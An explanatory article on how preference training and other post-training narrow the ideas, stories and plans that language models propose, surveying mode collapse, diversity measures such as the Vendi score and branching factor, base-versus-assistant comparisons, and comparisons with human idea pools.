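# How preference training narrows the options that language models propose

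## What a narrow set of options is and how it is measured

Language models trained to act as assistants tend to repeat the same few answers. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) shows a model that was given the request "Tell me a joke about coffee" five separate times and replied each time that the coffee filed a police report because it got mugged. The joke is passable, and a person who asks once has no reason to complain. The researchers' blog post on the same work shows Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, made by three competing companies, all telling it.

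A model's option set is the distinct ideas, plans or answers it proposes for one request, whether in one list or over many separate tries. The set narrows when the options become fewer or less varied. Researchers often call this "mode collapse", a term from an older family of image generators that tended to produce only a few kinds of picture. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, notes that the term has been used loosely for language models. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a short essay on the writer Gwern's website, suggests that the problem persists because post-training often improves the single default answer, while the loss of variety shows only across a large number of outputs.

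### How a model produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so for each request the model defines a probability distribution over all possible answers. Drawing from that distribution is called sampling.

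A narrow model puts most of its probability on a few answers, or on many answers that amount to the same thing. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model to name a US state, it gave California 95% of the time, Texas 4.8% and Ohio 0.2%. At those rates, five separate requests would all return California about 77% of the time.

Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution at each step. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so they sum to one. If two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10%, they stay the same at T = 1, become 75% and 25% at T = 2, and become roughly 99% and 1% at T = 0.5.

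The probabilities come from training, which has several stages. The first is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. A model that has had only pretraining is called a base model. It continues documents, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. All training after pretraining is called post-training.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate chosen example answers written by people or other models. If the examples all take the same approach to a kind of request, the model learns that approach.

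In preference training, a human or AI rater compares two answers to the same request and marks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model, the reward model, to give answers scores that predict these choices. The language model then generates its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the compared pairs, without a separate reward model, and raises the better answer's probability relative to the worse one's.

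Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards also scores the model's own answers, but it uses an automatic check, such as running a program against tests or comparing a final number with the known solution. This scoring does not depend on a rater's taste, so the method does not count as preference training.

### The 2022 observations

The phrase "mode collapse" spread among people who study language models largely through *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post published on 8 November 2022 by janus, a pseudonymous researcher then at the AI safety company Conjecture. janus originally ended the title with "due to RLHF", which attributed the collapse to the wrong stage of training.

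janus compared davinci, a base model in OpenAI's GPT-3 family, with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had post-trained to follow instructions. To the question "are bugs real?" text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same reply every time, often with more than 99% of the probability on a single next token. The reply was that there is no one answer. For a random whole number between 0 and 100, davinci spread its guesses fairly evenly, with a slight lean towards 42, while text-davinci-002 leaned heavily on 97. Describing a fair die in the prompt did not help. A prompt that imitated a Python interpreter did, and there text-davinci-002 came out flatter than davinci. (davinci was probably not the exact parent of text-davinci-002. janus thought code-davinci-002 the likelier one, and its random numbers looked much like davinci's.)

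janus tried to get more varied text by raising the temperature. At 1.4 little changed. At 1.9 the text soon became incoherent, but it followed the same template until the first nonsense token. When one token holds 99% of the probability and thousands of others share the rest, a temperature high enough to make the model pick something else also makes nonsense more likely. When janus changed words in the middle of a reply and let the model continue, it usually returned to the same ending.

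The original title of *Mysteries of mode collapse* turned out to be wrong. In a correction now at the top of the post, janus reports hearing from several credible sources that OpenAI did not train text-davinci-002 with RLHF. janus repeated this on 19 November in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, where commenters soon supplied OpenAI's own description of the training as supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. OpenAI did use RLHF for the model's successor, text-davinci-003, and Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* draws the same contrast. A follow-up post of March 2023, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reported more collapse in text-davinci-002 than in RLHF models, and found cases where RLHF models had more spread-out outputs than base models.

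Human preferences may still have played a part, because labellers' ratings decided which outputs went into the fine-tuning data. One commenter also relayed an answer from Jan Leike of OpenAI that those outputs came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few, if any, from base models. If the mix included an RLHF model, fine-tuning may have reproduced that model's tendencies. Nobody outside OpenAI could check this, so later work relies on models whose developers release a copy after each training stage.

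### Three things called diversity

The coffee joke example shows a lack of variety across repeated, separate requests. Variety can also be measured within a single list, by asking for twenty coffee jokes in one message and counting how many are really different. On a contested question, such as whether a city should ban cars from its centre, "diversity" often means the range of stances, or how many of the positions that reasonable people hold appear at all.

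A model can give similar outputs when a request is repeated but varied ones when asked for a list. Zhang and colleagues asked people to rate pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Jokes from single requests scored 1.83, and jokes written as part of a list scored 2.93. The gap was much smaller for poems (1.90 and 2.07) and almost absent for stories (2.74 and 2.76).

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) measured what share of the valid answers to simple questions a model covers as its list of answers gets longer. A single answer from Llama 8B, a small open model, covers 6%, up to ten answers cover 48%, and up to a hundred cover 92%. GPT-4o's figures are almost identical. A model that returns California nineteen times out of twenty when asked to name a state may well still be able to list most of the states.

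The range of stances a model covers is even more clearly distinct from how much it repeats itself. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls a set of responses "Overton-pluralistic" if it contains all the potentially reasonable answers to a question, and adds that a single response can qualify by combining them. A model that gives the same survey of six positions on car bans, word for word, every time covers a wide range of stances with no variation across repeated requests. A base model can do the opposite, arguing one position in each sample and showing variety only across many samples. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) observes that base models partly match the spread of opinion in their pretraining text, whereas long chat answers typically combine a few perspectives in one reply. More stances are not always better. The *Roadmap* warns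 that a poorly defined range of "reasonable" answers produces false balance.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) separates two further claims from the Overton one, and each needs its own evidence. A model is distributionally pluralistic if it gives each answer about as often as a named human group does. It is steerable if it faithfully adopts a perspective that the user specifies. For example, a steerable model told to speak as a dairy farmer must give an answer that dairy farmers would recognise as theirs, not just a different answer.

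### Proposing and choosing

Suppose a tenant has a leaking roof and a landlord who does not reply. The tenant could describe four options and ask a model which is best, and the model's ranking would reflect the values it has learned. If the tenant instead asks what to do, the model also chooses which options to propose, which settles much of the decision before any ranking begins. For example, if the reply never mentions getting together with the other tenants, the tenant cannot weigh that against a letter from a lawyer.

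How well a model chooses among options is therefore poor evidence of how wide a range it would propose. A model that names Ohio twice in a thousand requests for a US state could presumably still confirm that Ohio is a state. Multiple-choice tests, and tests that ask a model to pick the better of two answers, cannot detect a narrow option set because they supply the options.

### How researchers count options

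The oldest measures count word sequences. A researcher collects the model's answers, lists every run of, say, two or three consecutive words, and divides the number of different runs by the total. This is easy to compute and needs no judgement about meaning, but it can score answers as varied when their content is nearly the same. For the story opening "Without a goodbye," Zhang and colleagues show three direct answers in which a woman called Elara has vanished and left her side of the bed cold. One mentions a mug on the drying rack, another a lipstick stain, and another a half-read book. The measure counts these details as variety, although the reader gets the same story three times.

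Measures of variety in meaning usually begin with an embedding, a list of numbers that a separate model assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The most common measure is the average distance between all pairs of answers. Friedman and Dieng (2022) point out in *The Vendi Score* that this average levels off as variety grows. In a large sample split evenly between two unrelated kinds of answer, the average dissimilarity is 0.5. With four kinds it is 0.75, and with eight it is 0.875, so each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

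*NoveltyBench* (2025) counts functionally distinct answers. According to *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box* (2025), the model gives ten outputs per prompt at temperature 1, a classifier groups equivalent outputs, and the score is the number of groups. *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) adds that the classifier was trained on people's judgements of 1,000 pairs of outputs. Two answers count as distinct if the second gives the reader something new, and *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) uses a language model to judge nearly the same question. The count is easy to interpret, but it ignores how different the groups are and how evenly the outputs are spread among them, so nine copies of one answer plus one of another score the same as an even split between two. Ten samples also usually miss rare options, since an answer with a 1% chance of appearing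 in each output turns up in only about one in ten sets.

The Vendi score is an attempt at an effective number of different answers. For n answers, the researcher fills an n-by-n table K with the similarity of every pair, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, and divides every entry by n. The eigenvalues of that table, λ₁ to λₙ, are never negative and sum to one. If the answers fall into clean groups with nothing in common, the non-zero eigenvalues are just the groups' shares of the sample. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

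VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

If all four answers are identical, they form one group with a share of 1, so the entropy is 0 and the score is 1. If they form two pairs, identical within each pair and unrelated across pairs, the shares are ½ and ½, so the entropy is log 2 and the score is 2. In some other cases, a single number omits information about the set.

| Four answers | Eigenvalues | Vendi score |
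|---|---|---|
| All alike | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Two unrelated pairs | ½, ½, 0, 0 | 2 |
| Three alike, one unrelated | ¾, ¼, 0, 0 | about 1.75 |
| Two pairs, half similar to each other | ¾, ¼, 0, 0 | about 1.75 |
| All unrelated | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 4 |

A lopsided sample of two very different ideas and an even sample of two related ideas get exactly the same score.

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, distinguish three properties that get mixed up: variety is how many kinds there are, balance is how evenly the items divide among them, and disparity is how different the kinds are. They built sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, varying one property at a time, and checked whether 21 embedding-based measures ranked the sets correctly. None of the measures responded to one property alone. Average pairwise distance did poorly enough that Su and colleagues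 advise against it. Graph entropy did best overall, and they recommend the Vendi score next. Results also depended on the embedding model, and embeddings built to capture style could not detect differences in meaning. It is uncertain how far these findings apply to ten jokes or thirty short stories, since the test used very large sets of single encyclopedia sentences. They are still a reason for caution, because much of the published evidence on narrowing, including Zhang and colleagues' automatic scores, rests on average pairwise similarity.

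The Vendi score also ignores the quality of the answers, so four unrelated strings of gibberish would get the maximum score of 4. Friedman and Dieng say it should be used alongside a separate measure of quality. NoveltyBench includes such a measure and gives an answer a quality score only if it is not equivalent to an earlier one.

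## Ideas, stories and plans: post-trained models against their base models

Researchers can measure directly how post-training changes the options a model proposes by giving the same request to a base model and to the assistant built from it, sampling both many times and comparing the answers. Robert Kirk and colleagues made an early systematic study of this kind, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2024). According to *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025), the study used word-sequence counts and embeddings and found that RLHF reduced variety across samples. The subtitle of Mohammadi's *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (2024), *The Price of Debiasing Language Models*, presents lost creativity as a consequence of removing bias. Later comparisons use newer models and count ideas more directly.

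### Brainstorming and other open requests

Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026), in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, tested three small open models on 100 NoveltyBench prompts. The prompts ask for random picks, creative writing, opinions and facts with many right answers. They counted the distinct answers in ten tries per prompt, which is the benchmark's usual method. The last two columns below come from a separate test of 500 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of sentences.

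| Model | Distinct answers out of ten: base | Distinct answers out of ten: post-trained | Prompts followed exactly: base | Prompts followed exactly: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.78 | 2.56 | 35% | 82% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 8.17 | 5.57 | 23% | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.79 | 5.16 | 9% | 74% |

The base models score almost the same, while the post-trained versions range from 2.56 to 5.57, so the size of the loss probably depends a good deal on how the developer post-trains the model. The true gap between base and post-trained models may be larger than the table shows, because scores are capped at ten and the base models are already close to that.

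One prompt was a request for a monster, with a short backstory, for a game about a child who falls into an underground world. In ten tries, the post-trained Qwen3-4B used six names, including Hollow Echo, Glimmermaw and Gloomling, but the monster was always a translucent spirit tied to a lost child. The base model's monsters included a golem, a lich and a glitch left over from ancient technology.

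Some of the base model's answers began by extending the request. One added that the child finds a heart-shaped amulet that the monster wants, then made the monster a Heart Devourer. Another first added that the creature must embody a childhood fear. With such additions, each sample answers a slightly different question, which presumably explains some of the extra variety.

A second prompt shows a different problem with the count, which includes answers that don't do what the prompt asked. When asked to name one style of combat sport, the post-trained Llama-3.1-8B gave boxing eight times, karate once and judo once. The base model gave boxing four times and judo once. Of its other five answers, two were just "martial arts" and three were definitions or lists. If only answers that name one style are counted, the base model produced two styles and the post-trained model three.

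That is one prompt out of a hundred. Another part of the study suggests that many of the base models' extra answers were usable. Samuel and colleagues took 16 answers per prompt from each base model and 16 from its post-trained version, and had the post-trained model rewrite the base model's answers in its own style without changing their content. They discarded unsafe and low-scoring answers and paired the rest with answers of similar quality scores. They then trained the post-trained model with DPO to favour whichever answer in each pair was less like all the others.

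The number of distinct answers rose to 6.00 for Qwen, 7.43 for OLMo and 7.42 for Llama. Exact instruction-following barely changed for Qwen, improved slightly for OLMo and fell from 74% to 68% for Llama. When the researchers chose the pairs at random, OLMo reached only 5.76, so choosing less repetitive answers accounted for most of the gain. Telling the post-trained models to be original helped much less, raising Qwen from 2.56 to 3.75 and Llama hardly at all.

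### Random numbers, games and poems

Picking a random number is a useful test because the correct spread of answers is known in advance. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 for a whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 valid answers from each. They tested the base model in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and four post-trained versions of each size. One was Meta's own, and the other three were the supervised fine-tuning, DPO and final versions from the open Tulu 3 recipe.

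The base models already favoured 7, but the post-trained versions favoured it far more. Their distance from an even spread was roughly ten times the base model's, or more. Meta's version answered 7 most of the time. The 70-billion-parameter models did worse than the 8-billion ones.

When the researchers asked for ten numbers in one reply, however, three of the four post-trained versions at 70 billion parameters came closer to an even spread than the base model did, because they avoided repeats. Ten random draws from eleven numbers usually contain about three repeats. The base model's lists most often had three, while every post-trained version most often had none. A model can avoid repeating answers that are already in its reply, which is one reason why a single list may look varied when the answers to repeated requests do not.

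West and Potts also had the models play 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors against a program that used the models' move probabilities to choose its own moves. A random player would win as often as it lost. The 70-billion-parameter base model lost more often than it won, by 15 percentage points, and the post-trained versions did so by 21 to 50 points. In a hiding game against a similar opponent, random play would give a margin of +71 points. The large base model scored +51 and the best post-trained version +6. The models chose from a given set of moves in these games, so the results do not show how many options a model would think of.

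On each of four topics (coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones), the researchers took five four-line poems from each of the 70-billion-parameter base model, Meta's version and the finished Tulu model. People made 720 comparisons between pairs of poems, judging which was more original, which was more pleasant or which they preferred. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics but never the most pleasant one, and raters preferred its poem most on only one topic. Its poems also ranked low on preference overall, with a median rank of 10.5 out of 15.

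This contest judged the originality of each poem separately, so it does not measure how varied each model's set was. The published examples give only a small indication of that. All five coffee poems from Meta's version contain "lifting fog", and all five of its sleep poems begin with "Softly". The base model's coffee poems include one about brain receptors and another about poison and unrequited love.

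### The branching factor

Counting distinct ideas requires someone, or some classifier, to decide when two answers are the same. Yang and colleagues avoid this by measuring the model's token probabilities. They picture writing as a walk down a tree that forks at every token, and they ask how many real choices there are at a typical fork. If H is the entropy of the model's distribution over whole answers and N is the number of tokens in an answer, the branching factor is

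B = exp(H / N)

A model that always splits its probability evenly between two tokens has a branching factor of 2. If the split is always 80% and 20%, the branching factor is about 1.65, because the second token is possible but seldom chosen. A model that always puts all its probability on one token has a branching factor of 1.

There are too many possible answers to list, so the researchers estimate H from samples. They draw 50 answers per prompt at temperature 1. At each step, they compute the entropy of the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. They average this over the tokens in each answer and then over the 50 answers, and take the exponential. For long answers, they reduce computing time by using the average negative log-probability of the tokens the model drew. As answers get longer, this average approaches the same value. Fifty samples miss rare branches, so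 the figures are lower bounds, and the ratio between a base model and its post-trained version is more reliable than either figure.

Post-trained Llama 2 and Llama 3 models usually had a branching factor two to five times lower than their base models, on tasks that included exam questions, news writing and stories. At the first few tokens of an answer, it could fall from about 12 to about 1.2. Post-training affected the branching factor more than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt did. The fall was smallest in OLMo 2, an open model family.

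The researchers asked the models to continue 11 story plots written by people. In one publicly released series of models, the branching factor fell from 4.05 in the base model to 2.17 after preference training. That difference compounds with every token. Over ten tokens, a branching factor of 4.05 is equivalent to about 1.2 million equally likely continuations, and one of 2.17 to about 2,300.

Post-training explains only part of the narrowing within an answer. Base and post-trained models both become more predictable as they write, even after a prompt of random characters. When Yang and colleagues replaced the start of a model's own text with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then fell again in both kinds of model. Post-training lowers the initial branching factor and makes its early fall steeper.

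The branching factor also counts different wordings, which may not be different ideas. If a model splits evenly between two synonyms at one step, its branching factor there is 2, even though both words express the same idea. It scores close to 1 if it puts 99% on one opening and 1% on a very different one, although the rare opening would be new to the reader. The 2,300 continuations could all tell the same story in different words. The measure is good evidence that probability has become concentrated, and it supports the NoveltyBench counts but doesn't replace them.

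### Prompts, temperature and missing base models

Base models and chat models receive slightly different input. Chat models use a template that marks where the user's turn ends and the reply begins. Samuel and colleagues used these templates for the post-trained models and gave the base models the bare prompt. West and Potts sometimes reworded the instructions for the base model, because it responds better to a description of a situation than to a command.

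This could matter, because a few words in an assistant's style can narrow what a base model writes without any further training. In one experiment by Yang and colleagues, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model did most of the writing, and a smaller post-trained model supplied one word wherever the base model was unsure of the next token. Most of these insertions came early, and the base model's branching factor dropped soon after them. Some of the measured gap may therefore come from how the reply is set up and opened, in addition to the change in the model itself.

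Temperature also affects the comparison. The main experiments ran at temperature 1, which lowers base models' accuracy more. On science exam questions, the accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model fell from 78% at a restricted setting (temperature 0.6, with unlikely tokens removed) to 63.5% with unrestricted sampling at temperature 1. The post-trained version fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%. Someone who wanted good work from the base model would therefore lower the temperature and lose some variety. At the restricted setting, the two models' branching factors on these questions were nearly equal, at 1.31 and 1.28, although questions with one right answer leave little room for variety anyway.

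Raising the temperature of the post-trained model does not reverse the effect. West and Potts raised it for the 8-billion-parameter models, to as high as 3, until the next-token entropy at least matched the base model's. The post-trained versions still produced a less even spread of random numbers than the base models. Much of the extra probability had gone to outputs that were not valid answers.

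The largest gap in the evidence is that it does not cover the assistants most people use. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not usually release base versions of their leading models, so outsiders cannot run the same test on them. These comparisons use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models in the NoveltyBench comparison have 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the largest in the other two studies have 70 billion. Comparing only a base model with its final version also cannot separate the effects of preference training from those of supervised fine-tuning. That requires copies of the model from each training stage, such as those of Olmo 3.

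### Plans and courses of action

There is much less evidence on plans than on ideas. Plans are harder to test because a plan only counts if it works, and researchers have to decide when two sequences of actions amount to the same approach.

In *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) study agents, meaning language models that act step by step in an environment. To motivate the research, they describe a hypothetical agent that has to buy a laptop charger under a price limit. It could search, filter the results or compare products, but after standard post-training it would always go through one brand's page. If that page stopped working, the agent would have no other route.

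Developers often label a whole attempt as a success or a failure, and preference training then favours successful attempts over failed ones. These comparisons don't determine how the model should divide its probability among several approaches that all work, so it can put nearly all of it on one approach and still satisfy the training objective.

Direct Diversity Optimization, proposed by Ko and colleagues, changes both the data and the training target. A program takes a successful attempt, returns to a point partway through it, and prompts a much larger model for different actions from there. The larger model plays each alternative to the end to show whether it also succeeds. Training still favours successful actions over failed ones, but it also sets target odds among the successful ones. By default, these are the starting model's odds, flattened as they would be at a temperature of 2.

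The researchers score the result by sorting successful attempts into distinct approaches and dividing the number of approaches by the number of valid attempts. If six of ten valid attempts succeed and all use the same approach, the score is 0.1. If they use three approaches, it is 0.3. A second version of the score is lower when one approach dominates, so six successes split four, one and one among three approaches would score about 0.24.

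The tests used Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, on two grid-world games and a simulated online shop. Direct Diversity Optimization had the best combination of success and range among the post-training methods compared, and its agents recovered most often when the researchers replaced one of the agents' actions. On BabyAI, a navigation game, giving ordinary DPO the branching data raised its success rate by 8 percentage points but had a mixed effect on the range of approaches, so greater success did not reliably bring a wider choice of methods. Direct Diversity Optimization's new training target improved both success and range, with or without the branching data.

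These results do not establish that post-training removed plans the base model would have used. The study compares ways of training an agent, and its "Base" is Qwen3-1.7B before any training on these tasks, which may not be a model fresh from pretraining. The score also counts only successful approaches, so a base model that tried ten different approaches and failed with all of them would score zero.

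Yang and colleagues also ran a small test in which they gave models a task, a partly finished plan and a message about what had just happened. The branching factor of the next step was higher when the message invalidated part of the plan than when it said all was going as expected. This rise was smaller in more heavily post-trained models. That fits the idea that post-trained agents reconsider less when circumstances change, but the test measures how open the next step is, not how many workable plans there are. Neither study counts how many different plans a base model and its post-trained version would offer someone with an everyday problem, such as the tenant with the leaking roof.

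## Brainstorms and option lists: language models against people

A tenant with a leaking roof might think of four things to do, while a language model might list ten. But suppose a thousand tenants ask the model and nearly all of them get the same ten ideas. If they each thought about it separately, they would probably come up with far more than ten between them, because they have different experiences to draw on. For example, one might have a cousin who mends roofs, and another might once have taken a landlord to court.

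A model can therefore offer more options than most individuals and still cover a narrower range than a population does. Researchers' results depend largely on whether they compare one list from a model with one person's list, or many separate answers from a model with many people's answers.

### One experiment at both levels

Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) measured both in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*. They recruited 121 people online to think of ten fitness products each, one at a time. They kept the 99 who spent little time on other screens, because the rest might have looked for help. They then ran 99 separate sessions of GPT-4o, in which the model also gave one idea at a time and could see its earlier ideas.

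GPT-4o sorted every idea by the area of fitness it addressed, the psychological need it met and the form of the product. A portable dumbbell set for holidays, for example, counts as strength, convenience and traditional equipment. The three dimensions have 28 categories in total, which give 810 possible combinations. The researchers chose this method because embedding similarity depends on wording. A model's ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope scored 0.71, while two people's near-identical suggestions to eat more fruit scored only 0.37.

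| Measure | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| New categories per additional idea, within one list | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Different combinations among ten first ideas, one per person or session | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| Different combinations among all 990 ideas | 208 | 89 |

A single list from GPT-4o was as varied as a single person's, but GPT-4o's lists were more like one another than different people's lists were. This was already true of the first idea in each list, and the gap was larger for a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Ten identical ideas would cover three categories. Ten first ideas from people covered 14.3 on average, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o and 4.2 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

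When Deng and colleagues gave each GPT-4o session a different, randomly chosen character to play, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding, the total rose to 208 combinations, the same as for people. The narrow range is therefore the model's default behavior. These results cover only one kind of product, and the categories are broad enough to merge ideas that a buyer would consider different.

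### Single lists

Other research on single lists also gives models fairly good results. In the Divergent Association Task, a test of creativity, a person names ten words as unrelated to each other as possible. *CreativityNeuro* (Schapiro, Park and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that language models can score well into the 90th percentile of people. But an earlier study found GPT-3 less original than people on another standard test, which asks for unusual uses of everyday objects.

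In *Human vs. LLM-Generated Possibilities Shape Moral Judgments*, Kirfel, Engelmann and Nussberger cite Poulsen and DeDeo (2023) for the claim that models produce broader lists of possible actions than people, who often rely on a few default options. In their own study, participants blamed someone more for an action after considering alternatives from a model than after thinking of alternatives themselves, presumably because the person then seemed to have had better choices. A model's list can thus change what one reader believes was possible, even if every other reader gets much the same list.

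The order of a list matters too, since many people stop after the first few options. In *The shape of option generation in open-ended decision problems*, Srinivasan, Acierno and Phillips (2022) ran three experiments in which people listed options for realistic decisions. The first options tended to be good and similar to one another, while later ones were less good and less alike. The high value of the first options fits theories in which value helps determine what comes to mind.

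*Different Trajectories through Option Space in Humans and LLMs* (Dracheva and Phillips, 2024) found that language models and people move through the possible options differently. GPT-3 often went back to kinds of option it had already covered, whereas people moved on more steadily. GPT-4 went back less often than people and spent less time on each kind. If that holds generally, GPT-4's first three options may include more kinds than a person's first three. Both models are old, and the finding concerns the order of options in a list and doesn't measure how many the list contains.

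### Many answers against many people

Eight of the researchers who built *NoveltyBench* answered its 100 hand-written prompts, so their answers can be compared with a model's repeated answers to the same prompts. When asked for the best car to buy in 2023, the eight people named eight different cars, while all five published GPT-4o answers recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid. When asked to name a winner of the Fields Medal, a prize in mathematics, the eight people named seven different mathematicians, while GPT-4o named Maryam Mirzakhani in four of its five answers.

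The benchmark covered 20 post-trained models, most released in 2024. In ten tries per prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76 distinct answers and GPT-4o averaged 2.88. Smaller models often gave more varied answers. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 averaged 5.66 distinct answers, while the 27-billion-parameter version averaged 3.03.

The human group was only eight people, all of whom worked or studied at one institution, so the researchers treat the group's answers as a rough lower bound on human variety. However, the eight knew what the benchmark was for, which may have led them to avoid obvious answers.

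Rewording the prompt, or telling the model to give unique answers, increased variety only a little. Three leading models (Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro) roughly matched the eight people in variety when their previous answers were in the context and the prompt asked for a different one. This agrees with Deng and colleagues' result for fitness products, where ideas lacked variety between sessions but not within them.

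Whether repeating the same answer is a fault depends on the request. A person asked repeatedly for the best car will probably give the same answer each time, and nobody would call their thinking collapsed. A model that always recommends the RAV4 is just as consistent, but it gives that recommendation to millions of people who would otherwise have heard different ones.

### Idea pools with and without a model

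Researchers have worried for some time that brainstorming with a model makes different people's ideas more alike. Anderson, Shah and Kreminski's *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation* (2024) is an early study of the question, and later papers regularly cite it as a reason for concern. Newer experiments compare whole pools of ideas.

*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that people working without AI produced the most diverse pool of product ideas, with a score of 0.773. Earlier studies had often compared one long list from a model with one or a few ideas from each of many students. When the researchers instead had GPT-4o generate each idea in its own session, diversity fell sharply. Chatbot users also have separate conversations, so comparisons based on one long list probably understate the narrowing.

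The same researchers also had GPT-4o make each of 100 ideas bolder, in two rounds. This made the pool much less varied, though they had expected it to become more varied. Giving the model personas and constraints moved its ideas into areas that people had explored little, but the ideas still clustered heavily there. A narrow pool can therefore include options that a group of people would miss, and adding it to the group's own ideas could widen the overall range.

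*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) reports a similar gap for metaphors. The researchers had models imitate the human writers in their study, and every simulated pool of metaphors was less diverse than every human one. The most diverse simulation, by Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 75.3% of the diversity of the pool that people wrote without AI. Raising the temperature increased diversity up to a point, but the simulations approached human diversity only as their text became less fluent.

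In that study, AI polishing made the wording of people's metaphors more alike, and the researchers concluded that it was best for people to supply the ideas and AI to refine the expression. How someone uses a model may therefore matter as much as whether they use one. People who ask for ideas take on the model's narrow starting points, but those who already have an idea and want help with it mostly take on the model's style.

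Using several companies' models may not restore variety. In *IDEAFix* (2026), detailed briefs and creativity prompts could make individual ideas more novel, but the models' ideas stayed similar to one another and leaned heavily towards digital technology.

### Similar answers from different models

The best-known evidence for similarity between models comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They chose 100 open-ended requests from real conversations with ChatGPT and tested more than 70 models, 25 of which they report in detail. They had each model answer each request 50 times, then compared the answers' embeddings.

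When one model answered the same request several times, the average similarity among its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, both used the phrase "with bold, eye-catching" to advertise the same imaginary iPhone cases. Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page about success.

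These similarity scores are hard to interpret without a suitable comparison. Answers to unrelated requests score only about 0.11, but any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, obtained answers from 43 of the original models and looked at pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72.

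Between 20% and 32% of these different-idea pairs scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers decided which ideas were different. Jiang and colleagues had reported 61% for all pairs of answers to the same request, using a sampling method meant to increase variety. Pairs above 0.8 are therefore two to three times as common as they would be if every pair contained different ideas. The effect is real but much smaller than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests. The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* describes that comparison only as a reference for the scale, not as a matched baseline.

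Jiang and colleagues also took the 50 most similar answers to each request and counted how many of the 25 models had written them. The average was about eight. The count would be one if every model had a distinct way of answering, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that it would be about 22 if the models were interchangeable. Nobody has measured the count for 25 people answering 50 times each.

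Classifying the content avoids the problems with embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model read metaphors about time and record what each one compared time to. The original models used a river in 90.2% of their answers, and 15 more recent models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI did so in 80.5% of 750 answers. *Artificial Hivemind* had described two main groups, rivers and weavers, but weaving appeared in only 3.3% of the original answers, as one of many rare comparisons. Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so most requests would probably give a less extreme result.

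Neither team has a human comparison. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and a large group of people might well favour that metaphor too. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with online participants but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models, so they did not use the results. Such submissions will make human baselines increasingly difficult to collect. Deng and colleagues excluded 22 people for spending too long on other screens, which points to the same difficulty.

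### Why a gap with people does not identify its cause

Even a well-measured gap between people and an assistant does not show that preference training caused it. Pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and the particular chat format the assistant answered in could each make its answers more alike.

Pretraining may well be a cause of the narrowing. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) tested three base models. Given the opening "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", Llama 3.1 8B compared time to many things, including a rubber band and a worm. With "Sure! Happy to help." added in front, it compared time to a river in 87% of completions. With the same addition, OLMo 3 compared time to a thief in 85% of completions and Qwen3 did so in 76%. The base models evidently had these tendencies already, and a few assistant-style words brought them out, as in Yang and colleagues'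 experiment.

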